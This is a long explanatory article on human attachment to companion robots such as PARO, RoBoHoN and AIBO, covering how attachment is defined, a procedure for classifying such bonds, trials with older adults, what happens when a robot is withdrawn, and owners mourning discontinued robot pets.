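# Should physical robots be designed to discourage attachment, and how could that be tested?

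## What does it mean to be attached to a robot?

A social robot is a physical robot built to interact with people through speech, gesture, touch or expression. A companion robot is a social robot whose main purpose is company or comfort. Well-known examples are Paro, a robot seal that care homes use with older residents, and AIBO, Sony's robot dog. People who live or work with such machines often grow fond of them. People also grow fond of robots that were not designed to be liked, including robot vacuum cleaners and the bomb-disposal robots that soldiers use.

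A literacy project put a reading-companion robot in family homes for about six months. Four years later, Zhao and McEwen followed up with nineteen of the families. The children had outgrown the robot, but eighteen families still had it and described it as a member of the household, according to *What Are We Measuring?* (Khan, 2026).

A company that makes such a robot must decide whether to encourage ties like these, ignore them, or design the robot to keep them weak. *Exploring Emotional Connections*, a 2025 review of thirty studies by Mitchell and Jeon, recommends giving robots distinct personalities and memories of their users to deepen attachment. In the same list, it recommends features that send users back to friends and family, so that nobody becomes too dependent. Whether a designer can do both depends on what attachment is, and researchers disagree about that.

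### Attachment, deception and dependence

A person's bond with a robot is one-way, because the robot feels nothing in return. Khan and Blagrove (2026) describe the bodily side of this in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*. When two animals bond, each one's presence changes the other's body chemistry, and the two effects reinforce each other. A robot gives off cues that start this process in a person, but it has no comparable body for the person to affect. In *Examining attachment to robots*, Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues (2022) count one-way bonds among the risks of attachment, along with deception and subconscious influence over the user.

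Discussions of attachment often involve three other terms. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something that is not human. In *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?*, Bhatti and Robert (2023) want researchers to distinguish its mindless form, such as thanking a machine out of habit, from its mindful form, in which a person credits the machine with human qualities after thinking about it. Emotional deception means leading a user to believe, by design or by accident, that the robot has feelings it lacks. Emotional dependence means relying on the robot for emotional balance so much that its absence or influence harms the person. In *Autonomy*, the HRI Value Compass, a web guide to values in human-robot interaction, treats attachment as a problem at roughly this point, when it begins to displace or distort human relationships or a person's emotional balance.

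Anthropomorphism, emotional deception and dependence can each occur without the other two. Someone who names a robot vacuum cleaner and calls it "he" has anthropomorphised it, but may know that it feels nothing and may replace it without regret. A care home visitor who takes a robot seal for a live animal, and believes for ten minutes that it enjoys being stroked, has been emotionally deceived. The visitor has given the seal an animal's feelings, not a person's, and will not miss it. (If attributing any feeling to a robot counted as anthropomorphism, emotional deception would always involve it.) A man who cannot settle at night without a warm, softly moving robot beside him may depend on it while regarding it as a motorised heating pad.

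The distinction matters for design because the remedies differ. A label that reads "this robot has no feelings" might correct the care-home visitor, but it would not help the man who cannot sleep.

### Ainsworth's test

The psychologist John Bowlby described attachment in infants as a control system, something like a thermostat. The child keeps track of whether a protective adult is within reach. When alarm, pain, tiredness or the adult's absence pushes the child's sense of security below a set level, the child tries to get close to the adult again. Mary Ainsworth, who developed the theory with Bowlby, later set out how attachment differs from other close ties. As Khan and Blagrove list them, an affectional bond has five marks:

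1. It persists over time.
2. It is specific to one figure, whom another cannot replace.
3. It matters emotionally.
4. The person wants to stay near the figure or in contact.
5. Involuntary separation causes distress.

Such a bond becomes an attachment only if it also has a sixth feature, security. The person must turn to the partner for comfort when distressed (what psychologists call a safe haven) and must also use the partner as a secure base from which to explore. Many warm and lasting relationships lack this. Khan and Blagrove cite research on adults in which the security functions cluster together, separately from intimacy and the sharing of confidences. Adolescents, too, distinguish the people they go to for security from the friends they just spend time with.

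The test does not require a human partner. Researchers have found safe-haven and secure-base effects with pets, and some have extended the theory to God, though how far it applies is contested even there. Khan and Blagrove quote Granqvist, Mikulincer and Shaver as finding that believers' relationships with God meet the definition. Rabb, Law and colleagues, in *An Attachment Framework for Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), quote the same three psychologists as advising that these may be better called "attachment-like relationships rather than attachments proper".

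Most robot researchers use "attachment" loosely, for any emotional tie to a robot, so anyone who means a tie that passes Ainsworth's sixth test has to add "in the strict sense".

### The dispute over the word

Much of the loose use of "attachment" comes from product design. In a 2004 book on why people love everyday objects, Donald Norman treated attachment as the running total of a user's emotional episodes with a thing, and many robot researchers adopted this usage. In this sense, someone can be very attached to a favourite coffee cup whether or not they would look for it in a crisis.

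Rabb and colleagues tried to fit both usages on a spectrum from weak to strong attachment, based on four features: the secure base, the safe haven, seeking closeness, and distress at separation. Attachment is strong when all four are present to a high degree, and weak when only a few are present or all are faint. They also break the secure base and the safe haven into parts. A secure base, for instance, can meet physical needs, supply knowledge, connect a person to others and be dependably available. The Roomba vacuum cleaner meets one physical need, is nearly always available and gives its owners something to talk about, but it offers no comfort, so attachment to it is weak. Attachment to Paro is stronger, closer to attachment to a pet, because Paro soothes people and brings them together. It still falls short in meeting physical and intellectual needs and in causing strong distress at separation.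 Rabb and colleagues found hardly any studies that pointed to strong attachment to a robot.

A year later, Law and colleagues took a stricter view. As Khan and Blagrove quote them, they would reserve the word "attachment" for relationships that show all four features. The two papers have the same four authors, so the disagreement is more about labels than facts. Rabb and colleagues credit the stricter usage to earlier work by Collins and colleagues, who had also suggested using the four features to define a range of bonds.

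Mitchell and Jeon treat attachment as a spectrum. They found no settled definition, so they searched for five terms (attachment, bond, rapport, friendship and companionship) and treated the results as one body of work. They define human-robot attachment as an emotional bond that grows through prolonged interaction, a unique robot identity and effective communication. They chose not to apply Ainsworth's stricter test because they thought it would exclude useful data about weaker ties. They also note that a household robot may need only a weak tie to do its job.

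Khan and Blagrove accept that weak ties deserve study but think these ties need their own names. They object to a single scale mainly because the parts of a relationship do not rise and fall together. In the first long-term study of how infants form attachments, the person an infant singled out was not reliably the one who did most of the routine care, so greater exposure did not reliably lead to preference. Research on animals and humans likewise suggests that preferring a partner, being calmed by them and drawing security from them depend on separable mechanisms.

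One owner might happily accept an identical replacement robot but sleep badly without one, while another might refuse every replacement but sleep soundly with or without a robot. A single attachment score could rate them about the same. If the maker discontinued the model, though, a spare unit would solve the first owner's problem and do nothing for the second.

The case for sorting owners' ties to robots into separate kinds is not conclusive. The evidence that the parts of a tie can occur separately comes mostly from humans and other animals, and Khan and Blagrove themselves call its application to robots an inference that researchers still have to test. Sorting also discards information about degree, which someone tracking one owner over a year might want. But for deciding what a maker should do, knowing which kind of tie an owner has seems more useful than knowing its overall strength.

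### Four questions and six verdicts

Khan and Blagrove turn their position into a procedure of four questions about one person and one robot.

**Is there a tie at all?** The researcher looks for every mark on Ainsworth's list except specificity. The tie has to last after the robot stops being new, which takes at least a few weeks. The person has to seek contact voluntarily, show distress when contact is actually interrupted, and say that the relationship matters. The researcher can establish all of this from observation and records, without an experiment.

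Attachment has to be selective, meaning that the person prefers this robot to a matched alternative. Ideally, the two robots are physically identical and differ only in their history with the person.

**What does the robot regulate in the body?** A partner can dampen the stress response, dull pain, or help steady heart rate and sleep. Some of these effects appear only under strain, while others are continuous. A robot needs to have only one of them to count, provided a suitable comparison shows that the effect depends on that particular robot.

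A robot gives a person security only if the person seeks it out under stress or explores more freely when it is available. A robot that calms someone who never turned to it has had a physical effect on that person but has not acted as a safe haven. Because security comes from a particular figure, a study must first show that the person's response is specific to that robot.

Khan and Blagrove include the question about the body because they regard selectivity as easy to fake. A robot that uses its owner's name and recalls last week's conversation will create much of the appearance of a relationship, and a manufacturer can copy that persona to another machine. They argue that a copied persona cannot produce a bodily change that depends on one specific unit. Their test of selectivity predicts that an attached owner will prefer the original machine even after its history has moved elsewhere,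 so an owner who follows a beloved character into a new body would fail it. Yet they also recommend letting users carry their interaction history between vendors to soften the loss, which would help only if people attach at least partly to the history.

The answers lead to one of six verdicts, which Khan and Blagrove do not rank by strength. They separate "not met" from "not tested" so that a robot that failed a security test is not confused with one that nobody tested.

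| Verdict | Is there a tie? | Is it selective? | Does the robot regulate the body? | Does it give security? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment (strict sense) | Yes | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| Affective social bond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Affiliative preference | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Affectional tie | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Non-specific regulation | Not required | Not shown | Yes | Not shown |
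| No relationship to classify | Not shown | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

Suppose that a retired teacher has lived with a small companion robot for eight months. The robot's touch sensors record that she picks it up most evenings, although it does no chores for her. When it goes away for a ten-day repair, she is upset and keeps glancing at its charging stand, and she tells an interviewer that the robot matters to her. She therefore has an affectional tie to it. This conclusion doesn't rely on her pet name for the robot, since people name vacuum cleaners too.

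Now suppose the repair shop lends her an identical robot, and she keeps both for two weeks after her own comes back. She spends her evenings with the old one and leaves the loaner on a shelf. Her tie is selective, so it now counts as an affiliative preference. If she had used the two interchangeably, it would still count as an affectional tie, and the manufacturer could promise her a replacement in good conscience.

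Next she wears a heart monitor through a series of stressful phone calls. Her heart rate settles faster with her own robot in the room than when she is alone or with the loan unit. She therefore has an affective social bond. If both robots had calmed her equally, the effect would have come from that type of robot, and she would still be classed as having an affiliative preference.

Finally, she gets worrying news from her doctor. She calls her sister and does not go near the robot. Having the robot nearby also doesn't affect whether she tries new things. On this evidence, the robot gives her no security and she is not attached to it in the strict sense, though losing it could still hurt her. The case for strict attachment would be much stronger if she had gone straight to her own robot instead of the loan unit and calmed down while holding it.

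### What the published studies establish

Very few studies have collected evidence of this kind. All thirty studies in Mitchell and Jeon's review used subjective measures, such as questionnaires and interviews, and only nine added objective ones, such as contact time or facial expression. Seventeen took place in laboratories. Sixteen finished within a day, which is too short to observe a lasting bond, and the longest ran for four months. Nine studies used established psychological scales, including a friendship questionnaire, a love questionnaire and part of a scale for rapport between customers and employees. Three adapted scales for pet owners, and eight used original or unvalidated questions.

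Khan and Blagrove applied their procedure to a sample of published work. They asked only whether each study had relevant evidence, not whether it met their full design standards. Even so, they classified no study in the sample as showing attachment or an affective social bond. They classified seven as "no relationship to classify", and most of these had "bond" or "bonding" in the title or abstract. In one of the seven, sixteen participants listened to two robot speeches of under three minutes each and then rated a single statement about feeling a bond. Another followed a robot in a toddler classroom for five months, long enough to show persistence, but it measured the quality of the interaction, not distress at separation or whether the robot mattered to the children.

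Other studies did better on part of the test. The families' bond with the retired reading robot counts as an affectional tie, but nobody took the robot away, so nobody knows how they would have reacted. The sample's only explicit evidence of selectivity comes from owners who paid to keep an old AIBO running when they could have had a working replacement. This evidence is looser than the procedure requires, because the replacement was not an identical robot. One study found higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, in owners of companion robots than in non-owners. But contact with a robot lowered the stress hormone cortisol similarly in both groups, so there is no sign that the calming depended on a relationship.

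The studies with the best evidence about relationships are not the ones with the best evidence about the body. Khan and Blagrove conclude that no human-robot pair in the literature has been shown to meet both criteria for a bond, selectivity and regulation. They did not search the literature systematically, so a counterexample could exist. Their conclusion also rests more on a lack of tests than on failed tests. It gives no reason to think that owners' feelings are shallow, and it does not prove that withdrawing a robot is harmless.

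Attachment to a robot is hard to measure with questionnaires. A person can like a robot the way people like cats in general, without being attached to a particular one, and ratings of friendliness or cuddliness don't distinguish the two. Mitchell and Jeon argue that trait ratings capture factors associated with attachment, not attachment itself. Questions about trust don't isolate attachment either. Khan points out that people trust a vacuum cleaner that works well without being attached to it, while care-home residents have shown distress at losing Paro, which performs no task they could trust it to do. Even attachment scales may not agree with other signs of affection. In one study in the review, students built their own robots over two months and reported growing fond of them, but their scores on an adapted pet-attachment scale did not correlate significantly with their overall affection.

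Self-reports are still somewhat informative. Among 259 owners of Lovot, a wheeled home robot, answers to a pet-bonding scale correlated with the robot's activity logs, and hugging looked especially promising as a behavioural sign of bonding. This supports using questionnaires as one source of evidence among several. Khan and Blagrove rely on the owner's word for whether the tie matters, but not for selectivity, regulation or security, partly because people may not know the answer. An owner can truthfully report that she enjoys her robot without noticing that her resting level of arousal now depends on it. Repeated questioning may also change the tie being studied, because it prompts people to state, and so strengthen, a commitment they might not otherwise have formed.

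## What happens when older people live with a companion robot, and when it is taken away?

Discouraging attachment to a companion robot may reduce the good it does. In the best trials, companion robots modestly improved older people's mood or reduced their loneliness over a few weeks. None of those trials showed that the improvement depended on attachment. In the largest of them, a robot with its electronics disabled did nearly as well as a working one.

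### Effects on mood and loneliness

PARO, a robot seal, is one of the longest-studied companion robots. In *Living With Seal Robots*, Wada and Shibata (2007) describe the first month of an experiment in a Japanese care house, where two of the seals ran for more than nine hours a day. They interviewed the residents, mapped their social ties, filmed the common areas and tested urine samples for hormones linked to stress. Social interaction among the residents increased, and the urine tests suggested that their bodies were coping better with stress. The study had no comparison group, so part of the effect may have come from having something new to gather around.

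Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, ran a much stronger test. They randomly assigned 28 care facilities in Queensland, with 415 residents who had dementia, to three groups. Residents in the first group spent 15 minutes alone with a PARO, three afternoons a week for ten weeks. The second group had the same sessions with a PARO whose robotic functions were disabled, so it was just a plush toy. The third group received usual care. On video, residents with the working seal showed more pleasure and less agitation than those receiving usual care. Compared with the toy, the working seal was better only at engaging residents, who looked at it and talked to it more. A standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference among the three groups.

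This result is relevant to making robots less lifelike, because PARO's movements and sounds probably make it seem alive, yet they seem to have added little to residents' mood. But Moyle and colleagues did not measure attachment, and the residents' 45 minutes a week with PARO was far less contact than a person has with a robot at home.

The toy is also much cheaper than a PARO, which costs about $6,000. *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia* (Koh, Ang and Casey, 2021) cites an economic analysis in which the toy offered slightly better value for money. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a 2021 meta-analysis, includes more results from the Queensland team, in which residents with the working seal took fewer steps both at night and during the day. This could mean calmer sleep at night but less exercise during the day.

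The best recent evidence on older people living alone comes from Tokyo. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) randomly assigned 73 lonely people aged 65 or over to four weeks with a small talking robot, BOCCO emo, or to no service. Among the 68 who finished, loneliness fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 in the control group, on a scale from 20 to 80. Well-being also improved, but the robot had no significant effect on depression.

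The difference of 3.1 points is less than half the seven points that Murayama and Takase treated as meaningful when they planned the trial. Trained operators, working in shifts around the clock, wrote sympathetic replies to each participant's messages, and the robot spoke them aloud. Participants were in effect corresponding with people, so the trial also gives little evidence about a robot that produces its own replies.

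Psychiatric News' *Robot Pets May Improve Positive Affect in Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (2025) describes a pilot trial by Steven Albert and colleagues with 50 older people and their caregivers. Half of the older people received a robot cat or dog for four weeks. Their average score for positive emotion rose from 40.7 to 45.9, while the control group's fell from 43.7 to 41.6. Negative emotion did not differ between the groups. The caregivers supplied all the ratings and knew who had a robot, which could have inflated the benefit. Albert and colleagues suggest using a stuffed animal as the comparison next time.

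Other studies have found no clear benefit:

- Nagata, Satake and colleagues (2025), in *A Conversational Robot for Cognitively Impaired Older People Who Live Alone*, followed nine people for 16 weeks. Loneliness and depression scores fell slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount.
- Rebola and Malle (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of Older Adults’ Acceptance of Robot Companions*, gave 19 people a robot pet for six months. The participants liked it, but they had reported little loneliness or depression at the start, and neither fell further.
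- Baisch and Kolling (2026), in *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks*, lent a robot dinosaur to 29 people. Lonelier participants did not change their use of it any differently from the rest. Some measures of acceptance fell, especially among people with little social support. The researchers suggest that talking to a machine may remind lonely people that they are lonely.

Most of these studies were too small to detect a modest benefit, and some recruited people with little room to improve. Benefits may also fade. In a Korean study of a talking doll, depression had fallen at three months, but the improvement was gone by six months. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes the findings of earlier reviews as inconsistent.

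### Thirteen people give back a robot

Few researchers have studied what happens after a companion robot is taken away. For *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults*, Yamazaki, Nishio and colleagues (2023) lent a robot called RoBoHoN to 11 women and two men in the suburbs north of Osaka. Their average age was 83, and most had some cognitive decline. Twelve lived alone in their own homes, and one had a private room in a nursing home.

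RoBoHoN is a plastic humanoid about 20 centimetres tall. It sat in its charging station, moved its head and arms, said good morning and good night, sang, and answered simple questions about things like the weather. Participants kept it for 32 to 134 days.

On the day the robot was taken away and again two months later, participants rated several statements from 1 ("does not apply to me at all") to 5 ("applies to me very much"). Their average rating for "I feel close to RoBoHoN" barely changed, from 4.69 to 4.62, while their average for "I feel lonely" rose from 1.77 to 2.77.

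The participants also completed a questionnaire about their close relationships with people and with the robot. Both times they answered it, they were less uneasy about closeness with the robot than with people. One woman said she could tell the robot anything because it would not repeat what she said. Yamazaki and colleagues could not tell whether the robot was drawing people away from human company or making them more ready for it.

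In interviews at two months, 12 of the 13 said they had felt lonely because the robot was gone. Most said the feeling had passed quickly.

| How long the participant missed the robot | Participants | Days they had kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 107 |
| One to three days | 5 | 32 to 126 |
| One week | 4 | 85 to 128 |
| A month or more | 3 | 120 to 134 |

Those who recovered quickly tended to mention other demands on their attention, such as housework, an eye problem or a day-care centre. Of the three who took longer, one woman with poor hearing still thought about the robot about seven times a day. A neighbour had lent her a talking thermometer shaped like an animal, and her daughter was considering buying a RoBoHoN. Another missed the robot for a month but saw separation as part of life and hoped to meet other robots.

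The third was the nursing-home resident, who was still lonely after two months. She had screamed and yelled every day before the robot came. Her caregiver reported that she did so more often after it was taken away, especially at night. The caregiver only then realised how much talking to the robot had calmed her. But the resident had also become more aggressive towards certain residents while she had it. The caregiver opposed another temporary loan, fearing it would make matters worse.

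None of the 13 regretted having had the robot. Some kept habits they had formed with it. The nursing-home resident still opened and closed her curtains on time, and another woman made herself eat by imagining the robot was watching. A third said she had become more open with other people and had stayed that way. One participant may have been relieved when the robot left, according to her daughter, because she had worried about when its alarm would go off.

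### How much the withdrawal study can show

Most participants said that they had adjusted within a week, yet as a group they rated themselves a point lonelier two months later. These findings are compatible because the rating measured loneliness in general, and a person can stop missing a robot and still be lonelier than before. But the study can't show that the withdrawal caused the increase.

The study by Yamazaki and colleagues had no control group, and it took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people's social contact could change from month to month for reasons unrelated to robots. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Of the seven rated statements tested, only the one about participants' own loneliness changed significantly (p = 0.009), and that result misses the threshold of about 0.007 that a standard correction for seven tests would require.

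A bigger problem is that the researchers did not measure everyone's loneliness before the robot arrived. If participants started at about 2.8, the robot relieved their loneliness for a few months and they returned to where they began once it was removed, which would be a reason to let people keep their robots. If they started at 1.8, the loan left them worse off than if they had never had the robot, which would be a reason to hesitate before lending one.

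Nagata and colleagues' 2025 study may provide part of the missing baseline. Seven of its nine participants match people in the withdrawal study on age, sex and cognitive test result, and both studies used the same robot in the same area, so these seven are probably the same people. Nagata's team measured loneliness before the robot arrived, and it fell only slightly while the robot was there. This suggests the more worrying possibility, that people ended up lonelier than they began, though only weakly, because one study used a 20-question scale and the other a single statement.

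The exclusions probably bias the results in the other direction, making withdrawal look milder than it is. Of the 18 participants, two dropped out and three bought their own RoBoHoN when the researchers came to collect the loaned one. Yamazaki and colleagues excluded all five because they had no data on them after removal. The three buyers may well have been among the most attached. They also accepted a new unit in place of the old one, so their attachment may not have been selective. A maker could have spared them much of the distress by offering to sell them the robot.

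The finding that nobody had regrets also deserves some caution, because the interviewers asked participants whether they felt "fortunate in having kept company with" the robot. That wording makes a yes more likely, especially when participants are speaking to the people who lent them the robot.

Despite these problems, the interviews are good evidence that withdrawal often causes brief separation distress and sometimes causes distress that lasts for months. They are much weaker evidence of how common lasting distress is, because three in 13 is a rough figure from a sample that probably left out some of the people most likely to suffer.

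### Longer stays and a different kind of robot

Nagata, Satake and colleagues (2026), in *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot*, followed five women aged 85 to 90 who lived alone, had mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis, and kept a RoBoHoN at home. They had previously had the robot for two to five months, then gone without it for two months. Their dates, ages and family circumstances suggest that they were the first five participants in the withdrawal study, so the Osaka papers should not count as independent confirmation of one another.

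At the end of the 18 months, four of the five wanted to keep the robot. The fifth had tired of its repetitive conversation. Nagata and colleagues found no consistent psychological improvement. Depression scores rose in three women, one of whom had worsening kidney disease. All five had loneliness scores two to 12 points lower at 18 months than at the start, on a 20-to-80 scale, but the scores fluctuated in between.

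Even that drop is hard to interpret, because the researchers took the starting scores at the end of the two months without the robot. If the women still missed it then, some of their later improvement came from ending a separation that the researchers had caused. A trial that measures benefit this way could overstate it by including recovery from the distress of losing the robot.

Partway through, the team replaced each woman's customised robot with a standard model that looked identical. Four noticed no difference. The fifth became confused because the new robot's count of days since its first activation had reset. Nagata and colleagues recommend preserving such details when a robot has to be replaced, and planning ahead for its removal.

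*Living with a robot at home* (Hung, Case and colleagues, 2026) covers two projects, and robots were actually taken away in only one of them. In that one, researchers placed 20 telepresence robots in five Canadian care homes. These robots are screens on wheels that relatives can drive remotely during video calls. When the project ended, one resident with dementia grieved, telling the researchers, "I have a friend and he left." Another, who had also enjoyed the video visits, said his life would not change because he could still phone his family from his bed.

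The resident who grieved had liked seeing people through the robot, and lost that contact along with it. The indifferent resident had another way to reach the same people. This suggests that a care home could prevent some of the distress by arranging another way to do what the robot did, though two residents are too few to establish a rule.

In the American project, 33 people watched a demonstration of a delivery robot and answered a short survey. One asked to have it for longer, but nobody had lived with it. The project shows that people can become interested in a robot quickly, but it provides no evidence about how they react to losing one.

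### Dementia

People with dementia may get comfort from a robot, but they may also misunderstand what it is. Koh and colleagues reviewed nine studies of inexpensive robot cats and dogs, most of them with participants who had dementia. Several studies reported less agitation and more conversation, although the reviewers rated most of the research as poor to fair. Some participants mistook the pets for live animals, which caused problems while the robot was still there. A few refused the pet because they did not want the work of looking after it. One man asked for a cage and a collar and became frustrated by the duties he thought he had. Meowing made one person anxious about the cat's health, and when a cat rolled over, some people thought it was falling.

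*Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a 2023 scoping review, describes a ten-week study in which residents with milder impairment and less agitation gained more from PARO, a robot seal. The study's researchers advised against using it with highly agitated residents, though a care home might be most tempted to try it with them.

**Who notices distress?** In the withdrawal study, participants' average rating of their own loneliness rose by a full point. Relatives and care staff also rated how lonely they thought each participant was, but their average rose only from 2.53 to 2.80, which was not statistically significant. Relatives visited most participants about once a month and could easily have missed a bad week. The one report of increased screaming came from the nursing home, where staff were present day and night. A similar reaction in a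 private flat might have gone unrecorded.

The participants' own reports are not fully reliable either. One woman said she had not missed the robot at all, but her daughter believed she had been lonely on the first day and had then forgotten about it. On the day of removal, relatives also rated the participants as lonelier than the participants rated themselves. Some participants may have played down their loneliness with the researchers in the room. It would be safer to collect reports from both participants and relatives, along with records of sleep, appetite and behaviour from before the robot arrives.

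**Who consents?** Yamazaki and colleagues obtained written consent from participants and their families and told them that they could leave the study at any time. That covers the loan reasonably well. It covers the ending less well, because a person can't know in advance how attached they will become, and someone with a failing memory may not remember agreeing to give the robot back. The caregiver who opposed a second loan was making a judgement that nobody had asked the resident to make while she was calm and had the robot beside her. Families and care homes could have that conversation at the start and repeat it during the loan. (Whether it is wrong to let someone believe that a robot is alive is a separate moral question.)

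In care homes, robots seem to prompt human contact more often than they replace it. Koh and colleagues found that robot pets gave residents something to discuss with staff, relatives and each other. In the pilot trial that Psychiatric News describes, about half of the older people had dementia, and even those who ignored their pets showed them to visitors. But Hung and colleagues note that video visits by robot sometimes made in-person visits less frequent or less necessary. One woman dropped out of Nagata and colleagues' 2025 study because the robot kept interrupting her video calls with her family.

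The only randomised evidence on this question comes from people without dementia. Murayama and Takase asked participants how often they saw or phoned friends and relatives, and found that four weeks with a robot made no significant difference. A robot would probably take longer to replace human contact, as families gradually came to feel that a visit could wait.

### Who is at risk

The studies are too small to predict who will suffer when a robot is taken away, but one clue is how long they had it. Three of the five participants who kept RoBoHoN for at least 120 days missed it for a month or more, while none of the eight with shorter loans took more than a week to adjust. Some of those eight had kept it for 110 days or more, so 120 days is not a meaningful threshold. Even so, a short trial could easily miss people who would have trouble after a longer loan.

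Severity of cognitive decline is a poor guide to how badly someone will react to losing the robot, at least within the mild range that the withdrawal study covered. The nursing-home resident, who reacted worst, had one of the highest cognitive scores in the group.

Having few other people to turn to seems to matter more, but it doesn't fully explain how people react. The nursing-home resident had no living relatives, but neither did another participant, who had a visiting nurse and a care manager and adjusted in three days. Isolated people also don't always become attached. Baisch and Kolling found that people with little support warmed to their robot less over time.

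Loneliness questionnaires may also miss the people who rely on a robot most. In Nagata and colleagues' 2025 study, an 89-year-old woman had the lowest loneliness score of the nine participants before the robot arrived, but also the smallest social network. By the end of the 16 weeks, she said the robot was the only thing she could talk to. She is probably the same 89-year-old who missed the robot for a month in the withdrawal study. Asking her who she would talk to once the robot was gone would have revealed more about her reliance on it than her loneliness score did.

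## Why do owners mourn robot pets and home robots?

The people in the Osaka withdrawal study had borrowed their robots. Someone who buys a robot for themselves or for a child expects to keep it, but can lose it because many home robots depend on the manufacturer for spare parts, software or a server connection, and manufacturers sometimes stop providing them. Owners in Japan have held funerals for robot dogs, and parents in the United States have had to explain to their children why a robot would soon stop talking.

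### Repairs and funerals for AIBO

Sony sold about 150,000 AIBO robot dogs from 1999 to 2006, according to *Remembering AIBO*. Sony's engineers wanted AIBO to seem alive. In *Toward an Affective Sense of Life*, White and Katsuno write that it passed through four stages from infancy to adulthood, developed differently depending on how its owner treated it, and was meant to answer back now and then.

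According to The Star's *In Japan, robot dogs are for life -- and death* (2015), Sony kept repairing AIBOs until March 2014, when it closed its "AIBO Clinic". That year A-FUN, a firm founded by a former Sony engineer, began repairing them instead. In *The Lifecycle of Social Robots*, Kamino, Šabanović and Jung interviewed Nobuyuki and Emiko Norimatsu, the couple who run A-FUN, along with representatives of two robot makers and 13 owners.

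Emiko Norimatsu said that owners had assumed an AIBO couldn't die, because its parts could always be replaced. When Sony announced that it was giving up the product, owners realised that a robot nobody could repair was finished. The next breakdown could now be permanent, which helps explain why people grieved over the announcement even though many of their robots presumably still worked.

An A-FUN repair takes at least two weeks, may fail and can cost as much as $700. Owners do not always want the robot to come back looking new. The firm takes particular care over scratches because owners see them as a record of their life with the robot and say that removing them would make it a different AIBO.

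The funerals began because parts were scarce. A-FUN takes components from AIBOs that owners donate, and it needs five or six donated robots to rebuild one. Before the firm dismantles them, a Buddhist priest, Bungen Oi, holds a service at his temple. Daniel White attended one in spring 2018, where 109 AIBOs stood on a three-tiered altar in front of about 50 people, including more A-FUN employees than owners.

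Some of the robots on the altar were donated by people who may have been mourning a parent more than the robot. Emiko Norimatsu described a growing number of donations from people whose parents had died and who felt guilty about throwing out a cherished AIBO.

The mourners were also a small minority of owners. National Geographic's *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs* reported that about 800 AIBOs had been given funerals by April 2018, roughly 0.5% of all those sold. Other owners may have grieved without a ceremony, but Norimatsu recalled that many threw out their broken AIBOs before A-FUN offered repairs.

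People in Japan have held religious memorials for worn-out sewing needles since at least the Edo period, which began in 1603. White and Katsuno think this tradition explains only part of why owners hold funerals for robots. They emphasise the amusement that the priest and the owners get from treating the robots as alive, which they can do without deciding whether the robots really are.

People outside Japan also mourn robots. Kamino and colleagues cite an analysis of Twitter posts about the end of two home robots, Jibo and Kuri, and of the Mars rover Opportunity. People wrote about them in much the same language they used for living things. Nobody posting about the rover had lived with it, so we can't infer attachment from the language of mourning alone.

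### This AIBO or any AIBO?

Mourning would be better evidence of attachment if owners had turned down an equivalent robot. Knox and Watanabe's 2018 paper, based on interviews with AIBO owners and a repair firm, comes closest to showing this. Khan and Blagrove count the interviews as evidence of selectivity because the owners chose repair over a newer model.

But Sony sold no robot dog between 2006 and early 2018, so for most of that time owners had no newer model to turn down. They could have looked for a second-hand AIBO, which would have made a good comparison because it was nearly the same robot without the shared history. Khan and Blagrove do not report whether anyone had that choice, or how the price compared with a $700 repair. The interviews are good evidence that owners wanted their own robots back, but weaker evidence that they would have refused a replacement.

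Kamino and colleagues' interviews suggest that owners disagree about which part of a robot has to survive. It is the body for those who want scratches left alone. An owner of Lovot, a wheeled home robot, said that if his burned in a fire, he would be grateful to have its memories moved into a new one. A woman with an aibo, Sony's 2018 robot dog, found that idea troubling and said she would not know how to react to a new body with all the old memories.

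Another man had inherited his mother's aibo. It had been with her in hospital when she died, when no human visitors were allowed. He looked so much like her that the robot mistook him for her and approached him every day. He and his wife found this so hard to watch that they erased its memory. They kept the body and still play with it at the hour his mother used to.

A manufacturer could not satisfy all these people with one policy. Groove X, which makes Lovot, and Sharp, which makes RoBoHoN, both offer to transfer a robot's memories when they can no longer repair its body. A transfer would console the Lovot owner but might upset the woman with the aibo, and the bereaved son wanted the memories gone.

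Memory transfer can also help keep owners safe. After the Noto earthquake of January 2024, a Lovot owner asked on social media about taking the robot to a shelter. Groove X's chief executive, Kaname Hayashi, replied that the company had backed up the memories of any Lovot connected to the internet, and that owners should not feel guilty about leaving theirs behind.

Several of the 13 owners were already afraid of losing their robots. One had chosen an aibo over a real dog because she feared the death of a pet, and she now dreaded the end of product support. Some were stockpiling parts. But most worried about what would happen to the robot after their own death, and three friends had promised to look after one another's aibos. Kamino had recruited these owners during earlier fieldwork, so they are probably more devoted than the average buyer.

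Ichikura and colleagues (2024) found some support for selectivity when they developed a questionnaire with owners of the current aibo. Irreplaceability was one of five factors in how owners described the bond. Khan and Blagrove point out that this study had no comparison either. Owners who call their robot irreplaceable have not had to choose between it and an identical one.

### Robot vacuum cleaners

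People grow fond of robot vacuum cleaners, which have no face, voice or personality, so leaving out these features may not prevent attachment. Sung and colleagues interviewed people who had owned a robot vacuum for ten months on average. According to Khan and Blagrove's summary of the findings, owners named the machines, assigned them genders and altered their homes to accommodate them.

*The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) describes another study by Sung's group, which followed 30 households with a Roomba for six months. Families picked up clutter to help the robot and attributed a personality to its "antics". A machine that moves by itself and sometimes needs help may be enough to prompt this response.

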